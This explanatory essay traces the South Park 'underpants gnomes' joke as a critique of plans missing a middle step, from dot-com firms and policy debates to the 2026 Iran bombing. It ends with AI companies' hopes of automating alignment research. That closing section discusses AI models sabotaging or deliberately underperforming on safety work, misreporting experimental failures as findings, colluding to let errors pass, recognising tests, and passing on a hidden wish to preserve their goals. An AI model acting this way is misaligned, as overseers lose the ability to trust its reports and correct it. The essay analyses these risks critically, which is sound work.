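# Underpants gnomes: the missing middle step in plans and theories of victory

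## The South Park joke and how it became a criticism of plans

The underpants gnomes are characters in the American animated series *South Park*. In the episode "Gnomes", which Comedy Central first broadcast on 16 December 1998, they explain a business plan with three phases. Phase 1 is to collect underpants, Phase 2 is a question mark, and Phase 3 is profit. Journalists, economists and bloggers have since used the plan as shorthand for any plan that has a first action and a goal but lacks the middle step, Phase 2, which would explain how the action leads to the goal. Critics have complained that this step is missing from internet start-ups, foreign aid and health-care politics, and more recently from plans for making advanced artificial intelligence safe.

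Trey Parker and Matt Stone, who created the series, wrote the episode with Pam Brady. In its main plot, a national coffee chain called Harbucks plans to open beside a small café, and the café's owner ghostwrites a school report for his son Tweek and four classmates on how corporations crush family businesses. The report is so popular that the town arranges a vote on banning Harbucks, and the boys have to give another speech. They know nothing about corporations and, according to South Park Archives' *Gnomes*, they know nobody who does. Gnomes then arrive to steal Tweek's last pair of underpants. One tells the boys that this is big business, so the boys follow the gnomes home to learn from them.

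In their lair, the gnomes, who claim to be business experts, show the boys their chart. When one of the boys asks about Phase 2, a gnome answers that Phase 3 is profit. None of the gnomes can say what Phase 2 is. According to Comedy Central's summary of the episode, they agree to tell the boys about corporations in exchange for the boys' underwear.

The boys then tell the town that big corporations are good, the townspeople try Harbucks coffee and prefer it, and the chain stays. The phrase people use to mock business plans therefore comes from an episode that defends business. In *Cartman Shrugged*, published in Mises Daily, the literary critic Paul Cantor calls the episode the most fully developed defence of capitalism in the series. He reads the chart as showing how little the public knows about where profits come from. On this reading, Phase 2 is where entrepreneurs take risks, guess what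 consumers will want, and finance and organise production, and it looks like a question mark to people who have never thought about that work.

Reason's *The Heavens Fart*, a short reply to Cantor, objects that he missed an obvious parody of the badly reasoned business plans of the dot-com bubble, the boom in internet shares of the late 1990s. It adds that the episode makes fun of both corporate and anti-corporate cant. The scene supports *Reason* here, because the gnomes run the business themselves and still cannot fill in the box. Cantor partly concedes this when he writes that even the gnomes do not understand what they are doing. But Cantor's reading contains a warning for anyone who borrows the joke. A question mark can mean that a plan has no middle step, or that the person drawing the chart does not know what it is. Critics who compare somebody to the gnomes are claiming that the step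 does not exist, but sometimes they have shown only that they have not seen it.

### From internet companies to government policy

Failed internet companies were an early target. On 8 November 2001, the investment site The Motley Fool ran a column by Selena Maranjian titled "'South Park's' Investing Lesson". A couple of years after the crash, a poster in the Straight Dope message board thread *What caused the downfall of the "Dot coms"?* wrote that most of the failed companies had shared the gnomes' business model. The poster said they had all sorts of first steps, but very few could explain the second any better than the gnomes could. Another poster recalled interviewing at such companies and their father asking how the companies made money.

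According to a third poster, many of the same companies did have a middle step, which was to win market share by giving things away and then charge the customers who had grown loyal. But the customers had no loyalty, since they could find a competitor in seconds. Phase 2 was filled in wrongly, and investors still lost their money. Asking why the customers would stay would have saved them, but the gnomes' chart does not prompt anyone to ask that.

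Meanwhile, internet users turned the chart into a template for numbered lists, often of four lines, with a row of question marks in the third and "PROFIT!!!" in the fourth. Know Your Meme's *????* (2009), an entry in a catalogue of internet jokes, cites an April 2004 forum post whose author used the format and found it very funny but had no idea where it came from. An April 2006 article applied the comparison to the next generation of web companies, which were spending less than the dot-coms had but in many cases still could not explain their revenue.

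The joke had reached public policy by January 2006, when Econlib (2006), an economics blog, quoted the economist Larry White on a proposal by another economist, Jeffrey Sachs, for more aid to sub-Saharan Africa. In White's version, American taxpayers give more money to African governments or aid agencies in Phase 1, Phase 2 is a question mark, and Africa embarks on cumulative growth in Phase 3. But in the passage White quoted, Sachs directs the money to malaria control, food production, drinking water and sanitation, where donors can measure results. He adds that higher living standards would put civil society and poor governments in a better position to defend the rule of law. It is fair to doubt whether these steps would lead to growth that continues by itself, but White replaced them with a question mark instead of disputing any of them.

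A reader commenting on the post recalled an older joke, a flow diagram in which one box contained the words "a great miracle occurs here". The best-known version is a cartoon by Sidney Harris. Two scientists stand at a blackboard with "then a miracle occurs" written among the formulas, and one tells the other, "I think you should be more explicit here in step two." A poster in another Straight Dope thread, *Mathematics cartoon*, says it came from *American Scientist* in 1977. If this second-hand date is right, the complaint about step two was in print two decades before the gnomes appeared.

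In the *Wall Street Journal* of 26 May 2009, the columnist Bret Stephens applied the joke to most of Barack Obama's presidency, in a column that the blogger Jim G. (2009) reposted as *Obama and the South Park gnomes*. His main example was Obama's promise to close the prison at Guantánamo Bay: order it closed, question mark, closed. Stephens admitted that this was unfair for about two-thirds of the detainees, for whom Obama had described trials or repatriation. The missing step concerned the hundred or so whom the government could neither try nor release. The criticism is precise on that point, but it would have been stronger without the gnomes' chart, which makes the whole plan look blank.

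Stephens's other examples do not all have the same fault. He summed up the Middle East policy as talking to Iran and Syria and then enjoying peace, and quoted the scholar Angelo Codevilla, who asks why anything a diplomat says should lead the other side to give way. Codevilla was asking for a middle step. On energy, Stephens supplied a Phase 2, which was to overturn the first and second laws of thermodynamics. His complaint there was that the step is impossible, which is an overstatement. Wind is a diffuse source of energy and difficult to concentrate, but no law of physics forbids the attempt. By the last paragraph he was filling in the blanks himself with taxes, subsidies, regulations and mandates, which shows that he knew what Phase 2 was for many of these policies and disliked it.

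### Krugman and Yglesias, January 2010

Within a day of each other in January 2010, two liberal American commentators used the gnomes to criticize Democrats in Congress. The American Spectator's *Krugman Rips Off Yglesias?* quotes both.

On 21 January, the economist Paul Krugman used the joke to criticize some liberal House members who refused to pass the Senate's health care reform bill. The Senate had passed the bill on Christmas Eve, but on 19 January the Democrats lost a Senate seat in Massachusetts, and with it the sixty votes they needed to get past Republican obstruction. The House could no longer count on the Senate to pass an amended version, but it could still pass the Senate's bill as it stood. Krugman set out what he took to be the members' plan in three lines: "Reject the only bill that can be enacted any time soon," a row of question marks, and "Universal coverage!"

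The argument rests mostly on its first line, which asserts that no other bill is available. A House member who had a second bill in mind, and the votes for it, could have written it into line two. Krugman tried to rule out that reply. Econlib (2010) quotes him as saying that neither reaching out to Republicans nor passing only the popular parts of the reform would work. A reader there identified the second point as adverse selection: if insurers must accept everybody and nobody has to buy, healthy people wait until they fall ill, and premiums rise for those who remain. Krugman therefore did more than White had done with Sachs, because he considered two possible Phase 2s for his opponents and gave reasons against them.

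Some of Krugman's opponents did not have the plan he described. The month before, an article on the left-wing site Common Dreams (2009) had attacked him for supporting the Senate bill, which its author considered worse than nothing. Someone who believes that has reason to stop the bill whether or not a better one follows. The gnomes' chart fits only those members who said that voting no would bring universal coverage closer.

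In March 2010 the House passed the Senate bill by 219 votes to 212, with 34 Democrats and every Republican voting against it. The Glittering Eye's *House Passes Senate Healthcare Reform Bill* records that the House then approved a package of changes that Democrats in the two chambers had already negotiated. Reluctant members could therefore accept the bill and amend it at once, an option that Krugman's three lines leave out, though they still had to vote for the bill, as he was urging. Nobody knows what would have followed a rejection. Passing the bill did not fully achieve the goal in his third line either. Looking back years later, Krugman credits the law with bringing insurance to millions of Americans but notes that 8 percent of the population still had none.

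Matthew Yglesias had made his comparison a day earlier, about a jobs bill in the Senate. He wrote that a "bill to increase the number of people who have jobs" would clearly be a very good bill to pass. The difficulty is deciding what the bill will do. The House liberals in Krugman's list had a definite action, voting no, but like the gnomes they lacked a route from it to their goal. The jobs bill, described that way, doesn't even have an action, because its Phase 1 just restates Phase 3.

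The bill the Senate later passed did include a middle step, a tax credit for hiring. According to The American Prospect, the credit was worth 6.2 percent of wages for the rest of 2010, plus $1,000 if the worker stayed a year. The article points out that firms could claim it for people they would have hired anyway, and that private employers were already taking on about 4 million workers a month. Lawrence Mishel, president of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, put the likely gain at no more than a couple of hundred thousand jobs, when the country needed 11 million. Critics could raise these serious objections only because the bill stated a middle step, however weak, whose effect they could estimate.

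In a headline, *The American Spectator* accused Krugman of copying Yglesias, but the item below it gave another possible explanation, that the gnomes were becoming an "overused reference" for unimaginative bloggers. Ezra Klein had used them against conservatives in June 2009, and Megan McArdle had used them earlier when writing about the plans for General Motors. Writers kept using the reference, including in a 2026 article on the Iran war.

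### Sober names for Phase 2

Evaluators, who study whether social programmes work, and military strategists have their own terms for what the gnomes lack. A *causal mechanism*, an idea common to all the sciences, is the chain of events by which one thing produces another. *Realistic Evaluation* (1997), by Ray Pawson and Nick Tilley, gives the example of security cameras in car parks. A camera can't physically stop a break-in. If thefts fall after a council installs one, the reason may be that the police catch thieves on film, that thieves notice the camera and go elsewhere, or that drivers feel safer and use the car park more, which puts more witnesses there. The council needs to know which mechanism reduced thefts if it wants the same result in another car park.

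A *theory of change* is a written account of how a programme's activities should lead to its intended results. The evaluation researcher Carol Weiss did much to spread the term in 1995, when she argued that complex community programmes are hard to evaluate partly because their founders have never spelled out their assumptions. A job-training scheme's theory of change might say that trainees attend, they learn to weld, local firms want welders, and the firms hire them. An evaluator can then check each step separately, for example whether the trainees failed to learn or the firms failed to hire.

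The term *theory of victory* comes from military strategy and means an account of why a course of action would achieve its goal. A general who proposes to bomb an enemy's factories, for example, has to explain how the bombing would cut production, how the shortages would reach the front, and why the enemy's government would then settle rather than fight on. The last step depends on an opponent who is trying to make the plan fail, which a job-training scheme seldom has to deal with. People who write about AI have borrowed both terms and often use them interchangeably.

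In the AI plans, *superintelligence* means AI that is much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. *Alignment* means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. A highly capable system isn't necessarily aligned, because it can be extremely good at reaching goals and still have the wrong ones.

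## How to test whether a plan lacks its middle step

People who compare a plan to the gnomes' chart may be making any of three complaints, and each needs different evidence. The planners may have left the middle step blank, as the gnomes did. They may have named a step that only restates the goal, as the gnomes would have done by writing "make money from the underpants" in the middle box. Or they may have named a real step that their first action does not bring about. If the gnomes had planned to sell the underpants at a market, they would have had a Phase 2, but collecting used underwear doesn't produce buyers for it.

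Anyone can find a missing step by reading the plan, provided the plan is public and complete. Asking what someone would do to carry out a step helps to catch one that only restates the goal. Nobody can carry out "making money from the underpants" without first choosing something more definite, such as running a market stall. Showing that a stated step wouldn't work is hardest, because it takes knowledge of the world as well as of the plan. For example, a critic had to know something about internet shoppers to see this fault in the dot-com companies that gave things away to win loyal customers.

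Critics who use the joke may say a plan has no middle step even when they object to something else. That complaint is weak because a planner can answer it by naming any step at all. Krugman made a better case against the House liberals by arguing against two steps they might have named.

### Bombing Iran to bring down its government

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. President Trump told the Iranian people, "When we are finished, take over your government." Six weeks later the national security site War on the Rocks published *Regime Change in Iran, Underpants Gnomes, and the Phase II Problem* by Denis Prieur, who had served in the US Army, the Foreign Service and the intelligence community. Prieur (2026) reconstructs the reasoning behind Trump's appeal: Iranians already despise their rulers, whose policies have brought poverty and now air strikes, so they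 will rise up in overwhelming numbers and the government will fall.

To test this, Prieur works backwards from the goal, asking at each point what would have to be true just before it. A people can overthrow a dictatorship through an armed rebellion or an unarmed uprising. The United States and Israel briefly considered backing a Kurdish incursion and seem to have dropped the idea, which leaves the uprising. Just before an unarmed uprising succeeds, the security forces stop repressing it. They may remove the ruler themselves, as the Egyptian army did in 2011, or stand aside, as Georgian forces did in 2003. Political scientists call this *defection*. So the plan depends on whether bombing makes Iran's security forces more likely to defect.

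Prieur thinks the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps and its militia, the Basij, were very unlikely to defect. Both consist largely of volunteers, whereas conscripts keep ties to family, neighbours and classmates that make it hard for them to shoot at a crowd. Guards earn modest base pay but gain political influence and business opportunities as they rise. Basij members get preference in university admissions and for some government jobs. Prieur gives most weight to the two forces' record. They killed as many as 1,500 people during the fuel price protests of November 2019, and at least 6,000 in the crackdown on the protests that began in December 2025.

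These facts show that defection was unlikely before the bombing. Prieur looks to Serbia, the closest recent comparison, to judge whether the bombing changed that. NATO bombed Serbia in 1999, and protesters deposed its president, Slobodan Milošević, in October 2000. But that was more than a year later, and Prieur attributes the uprising to electoral fraud, a skilful underground movement called Otpor and American support for the opposition. Iran has no such movement, and its government is far more repressive than Milošević's was. Prieur adds that foreign attacks tend to rally citizens behind their rulers. The strikes also killed Ali Larijani, whom he considers the most moderate of Iran's leaders, and replaced an ageing supreme leader with a younger one who has closer ties to the Guards.

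Prieur overstates the history when he writes that nothing like the fall of the Russian Empire in the First World War ever happened again. It happened in Germany the following year, when a sailors' mutiny grew into a revolution that ended the monarchy while the country was still at war. But the Russian and German mutineers were mostly conscripts worn out by years of fighting, and an air campaign against a volunteer force does not reproduce those conditions. Prieur's account also suggests an argument for the campaign that he doesn't pursue. If forces stay loyal partly because the regime rewards them and seems to have a future, then bombing that ruined the Guards' businesses might weaken their loyalty. A defender of the campaign would have had to show that this effect outweighed the rallying of citizens and the promotion of hardliners.

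Prieur calls the fault "unjudgment", meaning that the planners leapt to the goal without thinking about the step between. Governments keep war plans secret, so the lack of a public explanation is weak evidence that nobody had one. His argument that bombing would not produce defections is stronger, because it does not depend on what the secret plans contained.

The optimists Prieur describes expect the regime to fall whatever happens in the war, because popular anger is too great and the protests keep returning in larger waves. Prieur hopes they are right, but says he has watched too many dictatorships totter and survive. He compares protest to fuel and defection to the oxidiser it needs to burn. The latest wave of protests began two months before the bombing, so if such waves do bring down the government, then by the optimists' own reasoning the bombing deserves little of the credit.

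Another reply is that regime change was never the aim. Trump said so on 1 April, adding that it had happened anyway because Iran's original leaders were dead. Prieur answers that a regime is a set of rules about who holds power, and the same rules govern the choice of the dead men's successors. The denial has some support. According to Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran*, official American military aims emphasised missiles, naval forces, armed groups abroad and the nuclear programme, although the leaders' statements and the opening strikes on Iran's leadership suggested a wider ambition. The middle step for the narrower aims is short and familiar, since bombs destroy missile factories. But on 2 March *After the strike* (O'Hanlon and Talmadge 2026) already described overthrowing the regime as one of Trump's aspirations, and his appeal to the Iranian people is hard to read any other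 way. Denying that regime change was the aim therefore defends the military campaign but not the appeal. A test of a plan should use a goal written down before the action starts, because planners can otherwise replace it later with one they have reached.

The Islamic Republic is still in power. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran continues executing protesters in bid to crush the next uprising* describes a campaign of hangings meant to break up protest networks. On 21 November, almost nine months after the first strikes, Miller (2026), in *Iran's Regime Deploys 60,000 Security Forces in Tehran*, reported that the forces in the capital were on full alert against a new uprising. Miller's outlet sides with the opposition, so the figure of 60,000 should be treated with caution. But such an outlet would have been eager to report mass defections, and it reported a deployment instead. Events have gone as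 Prieur expected, though nine months is too short to refute predictions that the government will eventually fall.

### What the action adds

Prieur asks whether bombing makes defection likelier, and the same question can be put to any plan in terms of probability. Call the first action A, the middle step M and the goal G, and write P(G|A) for the probability of reaching the goal if somebody takes the action. The goal can come about with the middle step or without it, so

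P(G|A) = P(M|A) × P(G|A, M) + P(not M|A) × P(G|A, not M).

The first product covers the planner's intended route to the goal, and the second covers every other route. The plan's effect is how much the action changes the probability of reaching the goal, P(G|A) − P(G|not A).

An action may not make the goal more likely, even if its middle step would. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the action gives the middle step a 5 percent chance of happening. If the step happens, the goal follows 60 percent of the time, and if it doesn't, 1 percent of the time. The probability of the goal given the action is then P(G|A) = 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0395. If the probability without the action was already 0.04, the action has added nothing.

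A planner who raised the chance of the middle step from 5 to 20 percent would have a 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.128 probability of reaching the goal, almost nine percentage points more than by doing nothing. But if the middle step had a 20 percent chance anyway, and led to the goal just as often, the probability without the action would also be 0.128, so the action would gain nothing. People defending a plan tend to argue that the middle step would work, which concerns P(G|A, M). In the case of Iran, hardly anyone disputes that the government would probably fall if the Guards laid down their arms. People disagree about whether P(M|A) is higher than P(M|not A).

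The formula also makes the three complaints easier to tell apart. If the planners have left the step blank, nobody can estimate P(M|A), because nobody knows what M is. If the step restates the goal, M and G are the same event, so P(G|A, M) is 1, P(G|A, not M) is 0, and the equation shrinks to P(G|A) = P(G|A), which is true but useless to the planner. If the step is real but the action doesn't bring it about, P(M|A) is no greater than P(M|not A).

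Working backwards usually turns up more than one step, and multiplying the probabilities of many steps can make a plan look less likely to succeed than it is. The AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the *multiple-stage fallacy*. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him about a 50 percent chance at each, and so about 2 percent overall. By March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74 percent.

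Yudkowsky finds three mistakes in estimates that multiply the probabilities of successive stages. Forecasters forget that each probability should assume the earlier stages succeeded; a candidate who has won four contests is stronger than he looked at the start. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1, so each added stage pulls the product down. Ten stages at 90 percent each give 35 percent and twenty give 12 percent, so a sceptic can get a low answer by splitting the plan into more stages.

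Yudkowsky goes too far in concluding that nobody should reason this way. He had also criticized the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the odds that cryonics, the freezing of the dead for later revival, will work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities did assume success at the earlier stages, and that he had left out other routes because one was far likelier than the rest. He asked to see more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. A commenter recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, used the method all the time. The formula above avoids two of the three mistakes if people fill it in honestly, since its probabilities are conditional and its second product covers the other routes. People will still be reluctant to use extreme numbers, and the best protection against that is to list few steps. Prieur's argument has only one step,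 defection, so the warning hardly applies to it.

### Asking people to explain the step

The most direct way to test a plan is to ask its supporters how the action leads to the goal. Psychologists have studied how people answer such questions. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil gave the name *illusion of explanatory depth* to people's tendency to think they understand how things work better than they do. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how their participants rated, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood 48 items, such as zips and can openers. The participants then wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of the items, answered a question that tested their understanding, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again.

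Yılmaz's (2021) master's thesis, *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth in Moral Versus Non-Moral Issues*, summarises 12 studies along these lines by Rozenblit and Keil. People rated their own understanding lower after trying to explain. They overrated their understanding of devices and of natural processes such as earthquakes, but were much more accurate about how well they knew capital cities, film plots or recipes. Yılmaz also describes a later experiment in which almost half the participants could not correctly complete a drawing of a bicycle with parts missing, and expert cyclists did no better than the others.

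One likely reason people write steps that only restate the goal is that such steps feel like explanations. According to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, people may confuse knowing what a device does with knowing how its parts do it. "A zip joins two pieces of cloth" feels like an explanation of a zip, and "the training scheme makes people employable" can likewise feel like an account of how the scheme gets them jobs.

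Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013), in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, applied the method to politics. In their first experiment, 198 Americans recruited online rated their understanding of six policies, including a flat tax and sanctions on Iran over its nuclear programme, and then explained how two of them would work. After the explanations, their average rating fell from 3.82 to 3.45 out of 7. Some participants also gave their position on each policy before and after explaining it. These positions became less extreme, with their average distance from the middle of the scale falling from 1.41 to 1.28 out of a possible 3.

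In the second experiment, some participants explained how a policy would work and others listed reasons for their opinion of it. The researchers analysed the 112 of 141 recruits who passed an attention check. The 47 who explained the policy became more moderate, while the 65 who listed reasons did not change their positions. This fits the view that people can give a reason by appealing to a value or a feeling, without knowing how the policy works. In the third experiment, the 92 participants analysed could give a 20-cent bonus to a campaign group. Among those who started with the strongest views, people who had explained how a policy would work were less likely to donate than people who had listed reasons.

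Later studies have not confirmed that asking for the middle step makes people more moderate, as well as humbler, as the experiments seemed to show. Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, repeated the second experiment twice, with 306 and 405 people, and the third with 343. Participants again claimed less understanding after explaining a policy, but their positions were as extreme as before. Yılmaz repeated the second experiment twice more, with 241 and 250 people. On policies that people did not regard as moral issues, where the effect should have been clearest, explaining mechanisms reduced claimed understanding and extremity no more than listing reasons did. Walker, Zhang and Cheng (2024), in *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism*, studied 5,139 people in Hong Kong after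 the political conflict there, using more controversial policies. Positions were more extreme when people had set out their understanding of a policy.

These samples are much larger than the original ones, and they leave little reason to expect that asking for Phase 2 will change anybody's mind. Even the loss of confidence is a poor guide to the plan. In the first of three experiments in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023), 240 people tried to explain one device and afterwards claimed to know less about other devices too. Across the series, people who had tried to explain a zip became less sure that they knew how snow forms. A supporter who falters when asked about the middle step may therefore be feeling a general doubt that has little to do with any gap in the plan. It makes more sense to judge the explanation itself, ideally a written one from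 the people who designed the plan, and to ask the critic for one as well, because somebody who is certain that a step cannot exist is also making a claim about how things work.

### When a blank is reasonable

Sometimes planners cannot name the middle step because nobody has found it yet, and they may still be right to begin. A drug company looking for a new antibiotic does not know which compound will work, but it can search for one by testing thousands of compounds against the bacterium. It gets feedback within days, because the bacteria either die or keep growing. It can continue as long as its money lasts, and it can afford to stop, because shelving the project costs only what it has spent on research. The company cannot yet say what M is, but it can estimate how often searches like this one succeed.

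The plan for an uprising in Iran met few of these conditions. Trump asked Iranians to act when the bombing was finished, so no one could find out whether they would rise up until it was over. Stopping was not easy either. More than a month of combat ended in a ceasefire, failed talks and a planned American blockade of the Strait of Hormuz.

The best-known example of a missing step in the AI industry is OpenAI's early plan for making money. In a public interview in May 2019, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had never had any revenue and had no idea how it might earn some. It had told investors that once it had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system to find a way to earn them a return. Altman admitted that this sounded like a television comedy, but said he believed it. The plan did include a process for making money, but the process could not begin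 until OpenAI had done the hardest thing it was trying to do, and until then the company would get no feedback on whether it worked.

OpenAI found its revenue sooner and in a more ordinary way. On 11 June 2020, Fortune reported the company's first product, a service that let developers use its language model GPT-3, which OpenAI soon charged for. In November 2022, OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT as a free research preview. Huge numbers of people used it, and within three months the company began selling subscriptions. Stratechery's 2025 *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* was about building a consumer tech company. People found the missing step by releasing products and seeing who would pay, without a generally intelligent system to advise them.

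OpenAI's success does not show that Altman's answer was a good one, since many dot-com companies lacked the same step and went bankrupt. Nor is revenue the same as the return he promised, because a company can sell a great deal and spend more. The missing step was tolerable in 2019 because OpenAI had other ways of looking for customers than the one he described, and because its investors knew the step was missing and could lose no more than they had put in. The second protection is absent when a company proposes to rely on automated alignment research, the use of AI systems to work out how to align more capable ones, because a failure could harm people who never agreed to the risk.

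## AI companies' plans to have AI solve alignment

On 3 September 2024, Sam Bowman, who led a technical safety research group at Anthropic, published *The Checklist*, his list of what an AI company must achieve for the development of superhuman AI to go well. Its three chapters cover preparation, "making the AI systems do our homework", and life after *transformative AI*, meaning AI that could replace people in any job they can do remotely, including AI research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz repeated the three chapter titles, adding a row of question marks to the second and the word "Profit" to the third.

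Most of Bowman's tasks are in the first chapter. He thinks Anthropic should stay close to the frontier of AI because safety researchers need the best models to study. It should align early transformative AI well, though not perfectly, and surround it with safeguards that would prevent serious harm even if a model were trying to cause it. It should also protect its models from theft, learn to interpret how they work internally, and prepare to pause if it can't make the next model safe. Bowman suggests testing the company's written safety policy by imagining that another developer adopts it under a leader who thinks the danger is nonsense. If the policy is well written, that developer will still behave safely, or at least fail publicly.

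In Bowman's list of tasks, models that match human researchers, but are not yet far beyond them, would do much of the research on aligning the stronger systems that come next. Before those systems arrive, he writes, developers must have "fully, perfectly solved" the core of alignment or a related problem, such as making AI reliably accept correction. People would have to follow the research well enough to be confident in their own assessment of it. The third chapter contains no tasks, because Bowman hopes none will be left by then. He presented the list as his own opinion and expected most of his colleagues to disagree with some of it.

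Mowshowitz objected that the list tells a company to do the safety work properly, but not how to do it or why completing the list would be enough. In his view, it treats alignment as a job where diligence is enough to succeed, when nobody knows what steps to follow. But he also wrote that carrying out the plan would leave everyone in a vastly better position than not carrying it out, and that if the first two chapters went well enough, the third might really be "profit".

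The question marks don't apply to most of the second chapter, which includes definite tasks such as defending models against the most capable governments, but they do fit the task on which the rest depends. "Solve alignment with the help of AI" states the goal and who will work on it, but not what they should try. One commenter made this criticism more precisely, pointing out that Bowman listed no concrete research bets that anybody was testing in advance. Another suggested replacing the question marks with "synthetic data".

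A reader replied to Mowshowitz that the gnomes comparison was so overused that it was hard to take seriously anything written after it, and that prototypes already showed how the middle step could work. In one, a language model proposed and tested new ways of training models on human preferences. In another, an AI agent ran experiments to find out what the parts of other models do. Someone else, who struggled to imagine automated alignment research working, answered that such demonstrations would not settle the matter. People disagree about whether today's alignment methods will carry over to stronger systems, and about whether AI's abilities might suddenly outpace its alignment. Only those who expect the methods to carry over will find the prototypes encouraging. Both prototypes also worked on problems where researchers could largely measure success, which is not true of much of alignment.

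### Where automated alignment research could fail

Automated alignment research requires an AI system that is capable enough to help and trustworthy enough to use. According to a 2025 post on Anthropic's research blog, if the company's models would sabotage safety work or deliberately underperform, it must either give up its best tools or trust them and let them spoil the work unnoticed. The post describes it as unlikely that researchers will understand alignment well enough in time, and even less likely that they will know they have. Bowman's safeguards would help against a model that tries to escape, which a company can block, but would do less about a model that stays where it is and does its research slightly badly.

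The system then has to produce good research. Epoch AI, which studies AI progress, tests models on its own employees' work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two best models met 65 percent of the requirements that a human's work would have to meet. Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of these submissions. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested six models, and none reached the employee standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings.

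Alignment research needs the same skills, but these weaknesses may not last. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its October tests because Claude Fable 5.1 usually managed it on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that work. In the November tests, two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. Companies have strong commercial reasons to make models better researchers, so this part of the plan may improve without special effort.

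Alignment research is harder to check than mathematics. A mathematician can accept a proof from an untrusted machine because a *proof checker*, a program that verifies each logical step, will reject a faulty one. No program can do this for the claim that a training method will leave some future system honest. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra illustrates the contrast. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reported in September that Astra had scored 97.6 percent on the hardest part of FrontierMath, a mathematics test. When Epoch had Astra run a small experiment on other models, Astra limited their output length so tightly that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

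Epoch's staff caught the mistake because they knew how such an experiment should go. In a safety study, the same mistake could make a dangerous model look safe, because a model that runs out of text before it misbehaves would count as well behaved. A company could have other AI systems check the work, but Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. Copies of one model are also likely to miss the same errors, and if the model is misaligned, they may all have the same reason to let errors through.

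Researchers can at least test the AI checkers on cases with known answers. For example, they can train a model to have a particular fault and see whether the checkers find it. Bowman's checklist proposes a similar test, using deliberately misaligned toy systems that try to get past the company's oversight. These tests can show that a checker isn't good enough, but a checker that passes may still miss faults that nobody planted, especially in a system clever enough to hide them.

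Finally, somebody has to apply the results to a stronger system than the ones that produced them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and adds that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A method could therefore work in every trial and fail on the first system for which it mattered.

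The work also has to be finished before that system arrives, and AI that speeds up alignment research speeds up the rest of AI research too. In November ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) argues that competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety because falling behind would hurt it too much. If so, alignment research may get a smaller share of the new AI labour than the research it has to keep up with.

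### The case for relying on AI researchers

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines the task narrowly in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*. Solving it means building superintelligent AI agents and being able to use their main abilities safely, without AI systems taking power from humanity. On this definition, people need safe help from a system that only just counts as superintelligent, which can then work on aligning the next one, rather than a method that works for the most powerful AI that could ever exist. Carlsmith also sees a key source of hope in weaker systems, roughly as able as people or better only in some fields, if they can greatly improve safety from then on. Later in the series, he says his overall picture particularly emphasises automated alignment research.

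Carlsmith adds that if the AI helpers can't find a safe way to go further, they can say so, and that humans working alone would not have done better. This is a good reply to anyone who demands a complete solution today, but it assumes that the helpers are honest and that their developers will listen if they report failure.

A commenter on Bowman's checklist similarly proposed a lower target. Developers would build AI no cleverer than the best human experts, make it trustworthy enough to rely on even where people can't check its answers, and then wait several years before building anything much cleverer. This is a clearer goal for the middle step than "solve alignment", but it requires both trust in unchecked work and the means to delay.

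*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a more detailed story. Developers first create AI agents as competent and trustworthy as the best people alive, then direct them to solve what remains of alignment. Ten thousand copies of the best researchers, each working at ten times human speed, would do 100,000 researcher-years of work in a year. But each copy would get only ten years of consecutive thought, which matters if some problems have to be solved in sequence. The post acknowledges this limit and suggests that the agents might arrange a short pause to gain time.

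Because developers may not be able to build agents that trustworthy, the post also describes a version that assumes less. Suppose developers can train an AI system that reliably follows instructions on machine-learning projects that would take a human expert twelve months. They ask it to build a system that follows instructions on 24-month projects. Many twelve-month agents could grade the new system together, or they could test it with questions they have the answers to and it doesn't. The new system then builds the next one, so no system has to align one much smarter than itself. The post suggests that partial alignment may lead to better alignment, and calls this a "basin of instruction following".

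A simple model shows what the basin requires. Let *e*ₙ be the amount by which generation *n* departs from its instructions, *k* the fraction of that fault which carries over to the next generation, and *d* the new fault that each round of training adds:

*e*ₙ₊₁ = *k* × *e*ₙ + *d*.

In an invented example, the starting fault is 10 and *d* is 1. If *k* is 0.5, the fault shrinks to 6, then 4, then 3, and settles near 2. If *k* is 1.2, it grows to 13, then 16.6, then about 21. The optimistic story holds only if *k* stays below 1 and *d* stays small as the systems become more capable. That seems plausible for ordinary errors, since each generation can look for its predecessor's mistakes. But if the fault is a system's hidden wish to preserve its own goals, the system has a reason to pass it on, and *k* could be 1 or more.

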